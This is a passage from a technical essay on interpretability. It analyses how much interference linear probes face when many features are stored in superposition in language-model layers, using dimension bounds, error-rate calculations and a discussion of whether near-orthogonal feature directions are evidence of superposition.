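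Vompa compared these encoders by replacing activations in the language model Qwen3-4B with each SAE's reconstruction. The model's prediction loss rose by 0.100 with an ordinary SAE and by 0.041 with matching pursuit. But it rose by 0.132 with a different iterative encoder that ran for 16 steps, so iteration alone does not guarantee an improvement. These losses measure how well the SAEs preserve the model's predictions, not which encoder recovers the model's true features.

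### Linear probes for most combinations

The k features in the last step of the lower-bound proof all push one probe in the same direction. An ordinary text may never contain that combination. Vompa therefore fixes a set of k active features, with values between −1 and 1, and draws the representation vectors of all m features independently at random from the unit sphere. Each feature's probe vector equals its representation vector. Without noise, all m readouts are within ε of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ if

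d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

The requirement grows with k instead of k² because random overlaps are as likely to be negative as positive, so they partly cancel. Vompa shows that the interference for a single feature reaches ε with probability at most 2e^(−dε²/2k). Adding up this bound over all m features gives the condition above.

Vompa fixes the active features before drawing the vectors, so the theorem does not guarantee that a single draw works for every set of active features. If δ is 0.01, the vectors fail on 1 per cent of inputs on average, and different draws fail on different inputs. Adding up the failure probabilities for every possible set would cover all sets at once, but the logarithm of the number of sets is roughly k log(m/k), which brings back the second factor of k.

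Vompa tested the calculation in simulations with k from 2 to 24, m from 512 to 4,096 and d from 64 to 512, running 40,000 trials for each combination of settings. In each trial, k randomly chosen features had the value 1, and the trial counted as a failure if any readout missed its true value by more than a given tolerance, from 0.1 to 0.9. Vompa then compared the observed failure rate with a prediction that treats the interference as normally distributed. The two agreed more closely as failures became rarer, down to a rate of 0.25 per cent, below which there were too few failures to compare.

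Other simulations tested whether a single threshold could separate the active features from the inactive ones. When Vompa rescaled every activation vector to the same length, as many language models do, the results did not change, because rescaling changes the signal and the interference by the same factor. Noise did affect the results because it uses up part of the error tolerance. If it uses up half, the theorem requires four times as many dimensions.

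The simulations used random directions, as the theorem assumes, so they test the formula but not whether trained networks satisfy its assumptions. Prieto and colleagues showed with toy networks that the directions learned in training depend on which features occur together. Vompa acknowledges that the connection to real language models is speculative.

### A million features in 4,096 dimensions

Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider an example with a million features, of which 100 are active at once. They calculate that a nonlinear decoder needs about 920 dimensions to recover the features and a linear decoder about 20,000. A typical transformer layer has 4,096 dimensions, which is more than enough for a nonlinear decoder but only about a fifth of what a linear one needs.

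Both numbers come from formulas that omit their constants. The first is 100 × ln(10,000), or about 921. The second is (10,000/ln 100) × ln(10,000), or exactly 20,000. Using base-2 logarithms would raise the first to about 1,330 but leave the second unchanged, because its formula divides one logarithm by another.

The proofs of the two sufficient conditions on linear probes do give constants. The table uses an error tolerance of 0.5 and a failure probability of 0.01.

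| Requirement | Formula | Without constants | With constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear decoder, every combination: sufficient | k ln(m/k) | 920 | not given |
| Linear probes, every combination: necessary | (k²/ln k) ln(m/k) | 20,000 | not given |
| Linear probes, every combination: sufficient | k² ln m | 138,000 | 2.6 million |
| Linear probes, one set and random directions: sufficient | k ln m | 1,400 | 15,300 |

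The last row comes from Vompa's condition, which requires (200/0.25) × ln(200,000,000) = 800 × 19.1, or about 15,300 dimensions. A layer of 4,096 dimensions is much too small for the guarantee, though it would seem more than large enough if the formula's constants were left out. A comparison that omits the constants therefore cannot show whether a particular layer is large enough.

The 2.6 million comes from the construction by Garg and colleagues, where μ is 0.5/100 = 0.005 and d has to be at least 80,000 × 32.2. The construction is useless in this case because it needs more dimensions than there are features. A million dimensions would already be enough to give every feature its own, with no interference. Adding up Vompa's failure probabilities over every set of 100 features and every combination of signs gives a smaller sufficient number of dimensions, about 885,000.

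The 20,000 figure has a more serious problem than a missing constant, because the theorem behind it does not apply to any useful error tolerance in this example. Garg and colleagues prove their lower bound only for tolerances above √5 × k^1.5/√m, which is 2.24 here. The feature values lie between −1 and 1, so a probe that always outputs 0 is never wrong by more than 1. For the theorem to apply to a tolerance of 0.5, there would have to be at most 36 active features or more than 20 million stored ones. Garg and colleagues consider the restriction unimportant because they are mainly interested in values of k near log m, which is 14 for a million features.

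Barin-Pacela and colleagues' conclusion still holds for probes that must work on every combination. This follows more simply from the inequality behind the overlap bounds that Shi and colleagues review. For any square matrix of rank d, the square of the sum of the diagonal entries is at most d times the sum of the squares of all entries.

If each probe is scaled so that bᵢ·aᵢ = 1, the diagonal of the matrix of products sums to m. For a probe's error to stay below 0.5 on every combination, the 100 largest interference products in its row can add up to at most about 0.5. The sum of the squares of the interference products in that row is largest when they are all about 0.005, and a million of them then contribute about 25. The diagonal entry adds 1, so each row contributes at most about 26, and d must be at least m²/(26m), or roughly 38,000.

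For yes-or-no answers with freely chosen thresholds, the products can be about twice as large, and the same calculation gives a minimum of about 9,700 dimensions. A layer of 4,096 dimensions is too small in both cases. This calculation has no unknown constants. The true requirement for values within 0.5 is between 38,000 and 885,000 dimensions.

### From the bounds to a particular probe

A defender of the linear representation hypothesis can't attribute a probe's errors to interference just because the layer has fewer dimensions than linear probes for all its features would need. Suppose a probe for French makes many errors in a layer of 4,096 dimensions, which stores a million features with 100 active at once. Linear probes for so many features would need at least 38,000 dimensions. This bound implies that some probe fails on some combination of features, but not that the French probe fails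 or that the combination ever occurs in a text.

No bound of this kind can show that a given probe must fail, because French could have its own dimension while the other 999,999 features share the remaining 4,095. The bound would still hold because other probes would fail.

When feature directions are random, interference can be far greater in the worst case than in the ordinary case. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions and a million features, the 100 features that most strongly raise a given probe's output would together add about 6 to it, compared with a signal of 1. But that is only one of about 10^442 possible sets of 100 features. For a set chosen without regard to the directions, Vompa's formula for a single feature puts the probability that interference reaches 0.5 at no more than 1.2 per cent, and the normal approximation gives about 0.15 per cent.

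With a million features, 0.15 per cent is about 1,500, so on almost every input some probes would be off by at least 0.5, even though the probe for any one feature would rarely be that far off. If the French probe is wrong on 30 per cent of texts, these numbers are evidence against interference as the cause, at least if the directions are close to random and the defender is right about m and k.

Vompa's figure of 15,300 dimensions cannot support the defender's inference either. That many dimensions are enough, but a smaller layer does not have to fail. The figure also covers all million readouts at once. For one given feature, 800 × ln(200), or about 4,200 dimensions, would be enough for the same failure probability of 1 per cent.

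The defender also doesn't know how many features the layer stores (m) or how many are active at once (k), and k matters more. With a million stored features, reducing the number active from 100 to 10 lowers the formula's result from 20,000 to 500, well below 4,096. With 100 active, raising the number stored from a million to a billion only increases the result from 20,000 to 35,000. The defender therefore needs an estimate of k that does not depend on how well the probe works.

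The lower-bound proof suggests that if interference causes the French probe's errors, they should occur mainly on texts that contain several features whose inner products with the probe have the same sign.

### What the bounds rule out

Once m, k and d are fixed, the bounds rule out some claims about the whole layer. For example, with a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the rank inequality shows that if 33 or more features can be active at once, no choice of directions and probes keeps every readout within 0.5 on every combination. If 66 or more can be active, no choice gives correct yes-or-no answers on every combination, whatever the thresholds. The random construction by Garg and colleagues proves that readouts within 0.5 are possible for up to 4 active features. Neither result covers 5 to 32 active features.

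These limits apply to linear accessibility, not linear representation. They are derived by assuming that features are stored linearly, so showing that some features are unreadable in such a layer does not refute linear storage. But someone who believes that the layer stores a million features linearly, with 100 active at once, cannot also claim that linear probes can read all of them in every combination. If researchers found that they could, she would have to lower her estimate of m or k, or drop the assumption that all combinations can occur.

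The rank inequality also constrains the products themselves, whatever k is. With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the root-mean-square product between a probe and another feature is at least 0.0156. Some probes can have products of at most 0.01 with every other feature, but if all of them did, the layer could store no more than about 6,900 features.

Researchers can use this last limit without knowing m, because it applies to any list of features for which they have estimated representation and probe vectors. If the list contains 10,000 features and the layer has 4,096 dimensions, some of the products between their vectors must exceed 0.01, so estimates in which none does must contain a mistake.

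## How interference noise depends on the number of active features

Elhage and colleagues described how one active feature makes others look slightly active, and how the effects of several active features can add up. Worst-case bounds do not give the typical size of this interference on an ordinary input, but one can calculate it under simple assumptions. It grows with the square root of the number of active features and shrinks with the square root of the number of dimensions.

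### The square-root law

Suppose the representation vectors are random unit vectors and each probe reads along its own feature's vector. Suppose also that features are active independently and that every active feature has the value 1. If k other features are active, the interference is the sum of the k dot products between their vectors and the probe's.

The typical size of one dot product follows from symmetry. The squared components of a unit vector along d perpendicular axes add up to 1, and a random unit vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so each squared component is 1/d on average. If we choose the probe vector as one of the axes, its dot product with a random representation vector is a single component, which is zero on average and has a typical size of 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, or about 0.016.

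The variances of the k independent dot products add up, which gives the interference a variance of k/d and a standard deviation of

√(k/d).

When many features are active, the interference is also roughly normally distributed.

The directions in a trained layer are fixed, so the randomness must come from the texts. The probe has a fixed dot product with each other feature, and about k of those features are active in each text. If the dot products average zero and their squares average 1/d, the interference has the same standard deviation across texts, √(k/d).

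If the representation vectors all have length 1, training cannot lower their average overlap by much, because random vectors are already close to the minimum that the rank inequality allows. Training can still influence which features overlap and in which direction.

Suppose now that a classifier answers "present" when the readout exceeds ½, and that half of the test texts contain the feature. The readouts centre on 1 for texts with the feature and on 0 for texts without it. The classifier is wrong when interference of more than ½ pushes the readout in the wrong direction. In a layer of 4,096 dimensions, the normal distribution gives these error rates:

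| Other active features (k) | Standard deviation of interference | Distance to threshold, in standard deviations | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.08 | 6.4 | almost none |
| 100 | 0.16 | 3.2 | 0.07% |
| 400 | 0.31 | 1.6 | 5.5% |
| 1,600 | 0.63 | 0.8 | 21% |

Each fourfold increase in k only doubles the standard deviation, but the error rate can rise much faster. Going from 100 to 400 active features multiplies the error rate by about 80, and a layer four times as wide would bring it back to 0.07 per cent. So although 4,096 dimensions are too few for every combination of 100 active features, they are plenty for a typical text.

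Typical interference depends on k and d but not on m, so it is the same whether the layer stores a million features or a billion, as long as the same number are active at once.

Researchers who study memory in neural networks already knew this kind of noise as crosstalk. *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (2018) calculates that a network can store 1 bit per neuron without superposition, about 0.5 bits when it adds two items and about 0.2 bits when it adds many. *Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information* (2020) reports simulations that added up random vectors until individual ones could no longer be retrieved. Under the looser of two criteria, the limit was roughly 50 vectors in 256 dimensions, 100 in 512 and 200 in 1,024. The ratio k/d is about 0.2 in each case, so the law gives a standard deviation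 of 0.44 for all three.

### Rare features and false alarms

The frequency of the probe's own feature affects the kind of errors the classifier makes, independently of k. With the threshold at ½, the classifier is equally likely to err whether or not a text has the feature, so its error rate doesn't depend on how rare the feature is. But if the feature is rare, nearly all the errors are false alarms.

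Suppose 100 other features are active and the feature occurs in 1 text in 10,000. Out of a million texts, 100 contain the feature, and the classifier detects nearly all of them. Interference also pushes about 690 of the other 999,900 texts over the threshold. The classifier therefore labels about 790 texts "present" and is right about 100 of them, a precision of 13 per cent. Labelling every text "absent" would produce fewer errors, 100 instead of about 690.

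Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes most of these false alarms. The classifier then produces about 4 false alarms and still finds 97 of the 100 texts, so its precision is 96 per cent. Low precision at a threshold of ½ is therefore weak evidence that interference has made a feature hard to read.

With 400 other active features, no threshold works well. A threshold of ½ produces about 55,000 false alarms. The threshold has to be about 1.3 for half of the "present" answers to be right, and the classifier then misses 83 of the 100 texts.

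### Why a good classifier can explain almost no variance

Many researchers evaluate a probe by the share of the feature's variance that it explains. If the m features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the average share across all features cannot exceed d/m for any set of linear probes.

The proof uses the m × m matrix of products bᵢ·aⱼ, whose rank is at most d. If each probe also includes a constant to correct its mean, the expected squared error, summed over all features, is the variance of one feature times the sum of the squared entries of

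(matrix of products) − (identity matrix).

Shi and colleagues use the fact that a matrix of rank d can match the m × m identity matrix in at most d independent directions. The squared differences between the entries of the two matrices therefore sum to at least m − d. The features' total variance corresponds to a sum of m, so the probes explain at most d/m of it.

For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the limit is 0.4 per cent. A probe with this score can still classify 99.93 per cent of balanced data correctly. With 100 features active on an average text, each feature occurs in 1 text in 10,000 and has a variance of about 0.0001. The interference has a variance of 100/4,096, or 0.024, which is 244 times as large. The feature therefore accounts for only 0.4 per cent of the variance of its readout, even though the readout clearly separates the few texts that contain the feature from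 the rest.

The number of active features, k, cancels out of this calculation because the feature's variance is about k/m and the interference's variance is k/d, giving a ratio of d/m. With 1,600 active features, the probe would still explain about 0.4 per cent of the variance, but the classifier would be wrong on 21 per cent of balanced data. Explained variance over all texts is therefore a poor measure of how much interference affects classification.

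The score also depends on how often the feature occurs in the test data. If half of the test texts contain the feature, its variance is 0.25 instead of 0.0001, and the same probe explains 91 per cent of it. The d/m limit does not apply to such a test set because the features no longer have equal variance. Without checking how often the feature occurred, critics therefore cannot conclude from a low explained variance that the feature is missing, nor can defenders cite the d/m limit to explain why a classifier is inaccurate.

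### Signs of interference in a probe's errors

If interference causes a probe's errors, the law implies that they should follow a pattern:

- The probe makes more errors when more features are active alongside its own, and when those features are stronger.
- It makes fewer errors in a wider layer with the same number of active features.
- A researcher who knows which features are active on a text, how strong they are and how they overlap with the probe can predict how far the readout will be off, and in which direction.

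Predicting a probe's errors from the active features is the strictest of these tests. A probe could also do worse on texts with many active features because those texts are longer or harder to label, but that would not explain why "December" raises the readout and "July" lowers it.

Average interference is not enough to predict a classifier's errors. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* splits the average interaction between two features into their overlap, how often they are active together, and how strong they are when both are active. Suppose one feature overlaps a probe by 0.02 and is active on half of all texts, while another overlaps it by 0.5 and is active on 2 per cent. Both have the value 1 when active, so each adds 0.01 to the average readout. The common feature shifts the readout by only 0.02 when active, which hardly ever changes the classifier's answer. The rare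 feature moves the readout from 0 to the threshold of 0.5, so the resulting errors would be concentrated on the 2 per cent of texts that contain it.

*Emergent phases of superposition* covers trained toy networks with 10,000 equally frequent features. In wide networks, the reconstruction error fell in proportion to 1/d, where d is the width, and grew roughly with the square of the average number of active features. The square is expected from the law, because having more active features increases both the number of features to read and the interference in each readout.

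The narrower networks left some features out entirely, and wider ones represented more. This can cancel the benefit of extra width, because only represented features interfere. In the paper's approximation, the variance of the interference depends on the number of represented features per dimension, which rose with width in the trained networks until nearly all features had a direction. A wider layer should therefore reduce interference reliably only above a critical width of order k log(m/k). A larger language model may also detect more features than a smaller one in the same text. If k doubled along with d, the law would predict no improvement.

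### Unequal strengths and normalised activations

If active features differ in strength, the law still holds with k replaced by a weighted count. Vompa derives that the variance of the interference is the sum of the squared strengths divided by d. What matters for classification is how strong the other features are relative to the probe's own, so the effective number of active features is

k_eff = Σ (zⱼ/zᵢ)², with the sum over all active j ≠ i.

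A feature ten times as strong as the probe's own adds as much interference noise as 100 features equal in strength to the probe's own. If the probe's feature is only half as strong as the others, each of the others adds as much noise as four features of equal strength. With 100 of these stronger features active, a classifier would be wrong on 5.5 per cent of balanced data instead of 0.07 per cent, even if the researcher lowered the threshold to half the weaker signal. If she left the threshold at ½, the classifier would miss half of the texts with the feature.

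Unequal strengths seem to be common in language models. Vompa found that feature strengths in activations from Qwen3-4B fell off steeply, with a few extreme outliers, whereas those from an image model were more even. If a few very strong features dominate the weighted count, the interference is no longer close to normally distributed, and the probe's errors should depend mainly on whether those features are present.

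Rescaling every activation vector to the same length, as many language models do, changes which errors a fixed threshold produces, but not how well the best threshold can separate the two groups of texts. The sum of k random unit vectors has a length of about √k, so rescaling it to length √d multiplies the readout by about √(d/k). The interference then has a standard deviation of about 1 for any k, while the signal is about √(d/k) and shrinks as more features become active.

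For example, suppose a researcher sets the threshold on texts with 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions. The signal is 6.4, so she chooses 3.2. On texts with 400 active features, the signal falls to 3.2, the same as the threshold, so the classifier misses half of the texts that contain the feature. Its false-alarm rate stays at 0.07 per cent. In such a layer, interference from additional features should cause missed detections, and an increase in false alarms would point to another cause.

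### Probes fitted to data

The calculation so far assumes that the probe reads along the representation vector. But researchers normally fit the probe to labelled texts, which can reduce or increase the interference.

Fitting a probe helps little if the features are uncorrelated, equally frequent and spread evenly over the space. Shi and colleagues show that under these conditions the best linear readout reduces the squared error by a factor of m/d, which is 244 for a million features in 4,096 dimensions. But by their formula, the best probe vector is the original vector divided by 244, which reduces the squared error by making the output close to zero for almost every text. A classifier using this vector would give exactly the same answers as before once its threshold was adjusted.

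A fitted probe does better if a small group of features causes much of the interference. Suppose 400 features are active on a typical text, 300 of them from a group of 1,000 common ones. The probe can avoid all interference from this group by being perpendicular to the group's 1,000 representation vectors. That leaves 3,096 dimensions and 100 interfering features, so the standard deviation falls from 0.31 to √(100/3,096), or 0.18. The error rate on balanced data drops from 5.5 to 0.3 per cent. A defender who uses √(k/d) to explain the errors of a well-trained probe may therefore overestimate the interference.

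With too few training texts, fitting has the opposite effect. A simple way to fit a probe is to take the average activation vector of n texts with the concept and subtract the average of n texts without it. The other features in these texts do not cancel completely, and what remains of them tilts the probe. Under the same assumptions as before, the variance of the interference becomes

(k/d)(1 + 2k/n).

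With k = 100 and n = 100, the variance triples and the error rate rises from 0.07 to 3.2 per cent. With n = 1,000, the error rate is 0.17 per cent. These extra errors also increase with the number of active features, so they are easy to confuse with errors from unavoidable interference. A researcher can tell them apart by adding training data, which removes the errors caused by the tilt but not those that a perfectly fitted probe would make.

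### Correlated features that add noise

Features in real texts are often correlated. A text about cooking activates many related features at once, and if their directions are similar, their dot products with an unrelated probe tend to have the same sign. Suppose 100 active features form 25 groups of four, and the four features in each group have the same dot product with the probe. Each group then contributes four times a single dot product, which has 16 times the variance. The total variance is 25 × 16/d, or 400/d, as if 400 independent features were active. The error rate in 4,096 dimensions is again 5.5 per cent, instead of the 0.07 per cent for 100 independent features.

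The opposite can happen if features that are often active together have directions that overlap less than average. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* reports this for some SAEs trained on activations from the small language model Pythia-160M. SAEs with tighter constraints on their encoders reduced the overlap specifically between features that were active together, while less constrained SAEs kept some of it. Because the pattern changed with the SAE's design, it may not reflect the directions that the language model uses.

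### Correlated features that help the readout

When other features are related to the one a probe reads, their interference can make the readout more accurate. For example, two words that always occur together might be stored in a single dimension, each with a representation vector of length 1/√2. The readout for either word is then ½z₁ + ½z₂. When both words occur, each readout gets half of its correct value from its own word and half from interference. If only one word occurred, both readouts would be ½.

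Prieto and colleagues derive a general version of this result for a network without a ReLU. The best such network keeps the d directions in which the data vary most. If these directions cover all the variation, the interference on feature i, after subtracting the averages, is

(1 − |aᵢ|²) zᵢ,

which is exactly the part of the signal that the feature's own contribution leaves out. If |aᵢ|² is 0.3, for instance, the related features supply the other 70 per cent.

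A network with a ReLU could instead keep features apart and filter out the interference. This requires a representation vector of about length 1 for each feature, so the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of features. They add up to only d in the solution that uses correlations, so training that penalises large weights favours that solution. The number of dimensions also matters. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on 12 artificial features correlated like the months of the year. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the networks arranged the features in a circle and used the correlations. With 6 to 10, they placed features in opposite pairs and filtered the interference with the ReLU. With 12, every feature had its own dimension.

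In their Wikipedia experiment, the researchers compared how well the network reconstructed a word on its own and in its normal context. Each input covered 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band members had almost no explained variance when presented alone, but more than 50 per cent in context. The other words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81 per cent of the validation inputs that contained it.

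"Christmas" gave a similar result. When the word appeared alone, its readout was 0.2 instead of 1. Other words, such as "December" and "day", made up part of the difference when they were present. Interference improved the reconstruction of "Christmas" in 81 per cent of the inputs that contained it. For "mbar", a unit of air pressure, interference helped in every case, because words such as "barometric" usually appeared nearby.

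The network did worst on "Beatles" when no other feature was active, whereas the square-root law predicts that errors increase with the number of active features. Additional features reduced the error because they were related to the word. A researcher who simply compared texts with few and many active features could therefore find that errors fall as more features become active, even if interference has a large effect on every readout.

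The errors should still be predictable from which features are active, but they occur on different texts. A network that relies on "December" to detect "Christmas" risks a false alarm whenever "December" appears without it. Prieto and colleagues found that the network suppressed such false alarms with a negative bias and the ReLU, but the bias also lowered the readout of "Christmas" in unusual contexts, where no related word compensated. A linear probe without a threshold can't suppress false alarms this way, so a text about December that never mentions Christmas could raise its output.

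The same network can contain both kinds of interference. In an 800-dimensional network, Prieto and colleagues tested which words a linear decoder could reconstruct, with a cut-off of 0.5. The 522 most frequent words met the cut-off, while only a nonlinear decoder could recover 4,073 others. In a 1,000-dimensional network, a linear decoder explained 98 per cent of the variance of the months, although no two of their directions were perpendicular.

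They also varied the length of the input texts. Longer texts contained more active words but also had stronger shared patterns, and a linear probe could reproduce a larger share of the network's output. Having more active features therefore does not necessarily make a representation less linear. Whether readouts became more accurate is unknown, because the probe's output was compared with the network's reconstruction, not with the words in the text.

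These were small networks built to reconstruct lists of words. The researchers found the same clusters of related words and the same circle of months in a two-layer transformer, but they did not test a pretrained language model. It remains unknown how much of a typical probe's interference is helpful in a large model.

### Evidence from language models

No published experiment appears to have varied the number of active features in a trained language model and measured how a probe's error changes, although one may exist. The existing evidence concerns other parts of the law.

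The best-supported part of the law is the size of the overlaps. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues on four families of open language models, in which the squared overlaps between representation vectors were proportional to 1/d. This matches the contribution of a single active feature in the law. *Predictable Confabulations* also assumes in its model that total interference depends on how many competing features are active and how strong they are. Shi and colleagues note that measurements on language models also fit the predicted 1/d decline in prediction loss, but that researchers have yet to establish the mechanism. Loss could fall with width for reasons other than reduced interference.

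*Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It uses the angles between concepts in language models to predict the models' mistakes, based on the idea that a model is more likely to make mistakes when interference prevents it from recovering the features it has to combine. This tests whether overlap matters, but it does not vary the number of active features. It also measures the model's errors rather than a linear probe's, and a model with nonlinear layers may read a feature correctly where a linear probe cannot.

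A researcher could test the effect of the number of active features, k, by taking texts that contain a concept and adding other material. This material would have to be unrelated to the concept, because related features could improve the readout and hide the effect. The researcher could measure any count proportional to k instead of k itself. Before normalisation, quadrupling k should double the standard deviation of the readout. After normalisation, the standard deviation should stay the same and the average readout for the concept should halve.

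## Whether near-orthogonal directions are evidence of superposition

Overlaps between feature directions in language models are small, and they shrink with width as assumed in the square-root law. Researchers often predict from this that if a layer stores features in superposition, unrelated features should lie at nearly right angles. This prediction doesn't test the interference explanation, because superposition theory doesn't entail it and even random vectors satisfy it.

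### What the theory implies about angles

The dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 when the vectors are at right angles, and 1 or −1 when they lie on the same line.

If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, and each feature has its own direction, the directions cannot all be perpendicular to each other. Superposition alone implies nothing more about the angles between them. "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) describes small networks that stored some features in opposite pairs, with an overlap of −1, and others in triangles, with overlaps of −½. These angles are far from right angles, yet the networks recovered sparse features well because the ReLU removed most of the interference.

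A defender of the linear representation hypothesis can derive nearly orthogonal directions only by also assuming that the readouts are linear, that many features are active at once, and that each probe reads along its own feature's representation vector. Under these assumptions, small overlaps between the vectors keep interference low, which could lead training to favour them. However, Shi and colleagues caution that the geometric bounds in their survey limit which arrangements are possible but don't predict which one training will produce.

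Feature directions can also be nearly perpendicular without superposition. A layer with 4,096 dimensions that stores only 1,000 features has room for all of them to be exactly perpendicular, and slight deviations from 90 degrees would not show that it stores any more features.

### The smallest possible overlap and the overlap expected by chance

The Welch bound, published in 1974, limits how far apart m unit vectors in d dimensions can be when m exceeds d:

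largest |aᵢ·aⱼ| ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1))).

By the rank inequality, the squared dot products add up to at least m²/d. The vectors' products with themselves contribute m of this. Dividing the rest by m(m − 1), the number of other products, gives the smallest possible average squared overlap between different vectors. The largest overlap is at least the square root of that average.

For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is 0.0156, or an angle of 89.1 degrees. Random directions typically overlap by 1/√d, which is only about 0.2 per cent larger. The largest overlap among them is greater because there are about 500 billion pairs. The random-sign calculation by Garg and colleagues implies that this largest overlap is more likely than not to be below 0.12, and a normal approximation puts it near 0.11. Even the closest pair is therefore about 83 degrees apart.

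An overlap of 0.02 between the directions for "French" and "dog" is what we would expect from two random vectors. A researcher would be just as likely to find it if the layer stored a thousand features or a million, or if her method of finding directions had returned noise.

The bound is also a poor guide to the number of features, because it rises only from 0.011 for 8,192 directions to 0.0156 for a million and can never exceed 1/√d. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference*, give a family of Welch bounds that use higher powers of the overlaps and keep rising for longer as directions are added. With fourth powers, the largest overlap among a billion directions must be at least 0.0185. But all these bounds hold for any set of unit vectors, so measurements that satisfy them cannot confirm anything about the network.

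*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) calls it surprising that semantically unrelated concepts are almost perpendicular in the language model LLaMA-2, but random directions in such a high-dimensional space would usually be almost perpendicular too. The paper suggests an explanation based on the vectors that represent a concept on the input side and the output side of the model's last step. The dot product of these vectors is large when they represent the same concept, so the vectors tend to be long. Fitting the training data, however, often requires small dot products between different concepts. Dividing a small dot product by large lengths gives a cosine near zero, which means an angle close to 90 degrees. This explanation does not involve a shortage of dimensions.

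### The causal inner product

Angles in a language model's last layer also depend on a choice of coordinates that training does not determine. There, the model computes the dot product y·u of its activation vector y with each word's unembedding vector u. The word's probability is proportional to the exponential of this product. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that one can stretch or shear all the unembedding vectors and make a compensating change to the activations without altering any prediction. Such a change can turn the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. The training objective depends only on the predictions, so it has the same value for both geometries.

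Park and colleagues therefore looked for a measure of angle that reflects meaning. They define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary freely. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, for example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not separable, because a word can't undergo both changes at once. A causal inner product replaces the ordinary dot product with one under which all causally separable concepts are perpendicular.

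To find one, Park and colleagues assume that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French tells us almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption narrows the choice without settling it, and from the remaining options they take the simplest:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹v,

where C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which records how much they vary in each direction. Using this formula is equivalent to first "whitening" the word vectors, a rescaling after which they vary equally in every direction, and then taking ordinary dot products.

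They tested the formula on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. To find each concept's direction, they averaged the differences between the vectors of paired words. Most of the 27 directions were nearly perpendicular to one another, but those for related concepts overlapped, such as the ten concerning verb forms and the four concerning pairs of languages. Capitalisation also overlapped with every language pair except French and Spanish, perhaps because those two languages have similar rules for capital letters.

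Park and colleagues offered this near-orthogonality as evidence that the formula respects meaning, not as evidence of superposition. It would be poor evidence of superposition, because 27 directions can all be at exact right angles to each other in a space of thousands of dimensions. Even if the directions were random, the largest overlap among the 351 pairs would be about 0.05 in 4,096 dimensions.

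### The objection and the reply

Golechha and co-authors object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2024) that whitening and high dimension together make almost all directions nearly perpendicular. They mainly criticise a later paper from the same line of work, which claims that the direction for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "animal". They reran that paper's code with different word lists on Gemma-2B, a language model with 2,048 dimensions. They found the same right angles for joy and sadness, which they had expected to point in opposite directions, and for categories filled with unrelated words. The right angles also appeared when they replaced the trained word vectors with random ones.

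Part of the objection follows from algebra. Whitening gives the word vectors the same variance in every direction, so the sum of the squared dot products over all pairs of words depends only on the size of the vocabulary and the number of dimensions. If the whitened vectors have similar lengths, their typical overlap is the smallest that the Welch bound allows, no matter what the model has learned. The overlap between two particular concepts can still be informative, and the blocks of verbs and languages are hard to attribute to chance.

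One of the later paper's authors replied in the comments on an earlier version of the objection, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, and wrote that the plot for joy and sadness never used an estimate of the direction for joy. When both directions were estimated, their overlap was 0.22, about ten times the chance level of 0.022 in 2,048 dimensions. The author agreed that the original experiments had lacked baselines and described new ones. The right angle disappeared when random directions replaced "animal". When the researchers shuffled the word vectors, the right angle remained as long as the words for the narrower category were also among those for the broader one, but disappeared when they estimated the two directions from separate words. For real categories, it remained even when they used separate words.

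Lee and colleagues find the baseline with random directions uninformative, and writing out the product shows why:

(mammal − animal)·animal = mammal·animal − |animal|².

The dot product (mammal − animal)·animal equals mammal·animal − |animal|². If a random vector r replaces "animal", the first term is close to zero and the result is about −|r|², so the two vectors are no longer at right angles. The test with separate words is better because it compares real categories with shuffled ones of the same size. But the right angle that remains in that test is possible only if mammal·animal equals |animal|², which means the vector for "mammal" contains the whole vector for "animal". The real categories therefore differed from the shuffled ones because related concepts overlapped heavily.

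The reply therefore gives good reason to think that these directions reflect meaning. But it doesn't provide a baseline for the near-right angles between unrelated concepts, such as gender and language, which superposition supposedly predicts. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) nevertheless treats such angles (causal inner products near zero) as a sign that a model represents two language concepts separately. Lee and colleagues add that the theory behind the causal inner product covers only the last layer, whereas many probing experiments use earlier layers.

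### Accurate readouts from nearly parallel directions

Even if trained networks did not show nearly right angles, superposition and accurate linear readout could both survive. Garg and colleagues prove that a layer can store features along almost the same direction and still make all of them linearly accessible. They start with nearly perpendicular unit vectors c₁ to cₘ and two more, a* and b*, and define

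aᵢ = cᵢ + s·a* and bᵢ = cᵢ + s·b*,

where s is a large number. Every representation vector now has a big component along a*, so they all point in nearly the same direction. So do the probe vectors, which share a big component along b*.

Two features in four dimensions are enough to see why the probes still work. With s = 10, the vectors are

- a₁ = (1, 0, 10, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1, 10, 0),
- b₁ = (1, 0, 0, 10) and b₂ = (0, 1, 0, 10).

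The two representation vectors have a cosine of 0.99, an angle of about 8 degrees. But b₁·a₁ = 1 and b₁·a₂ = 0, so the first probe reads its feature exactly and is unaffected by the other. Both probes have zero weight on the third position, which the features share, and most of their weight on a position that is always zero. Each probe is almost perpendicular to its own feature's representation vector, with a cosine of 0.01.

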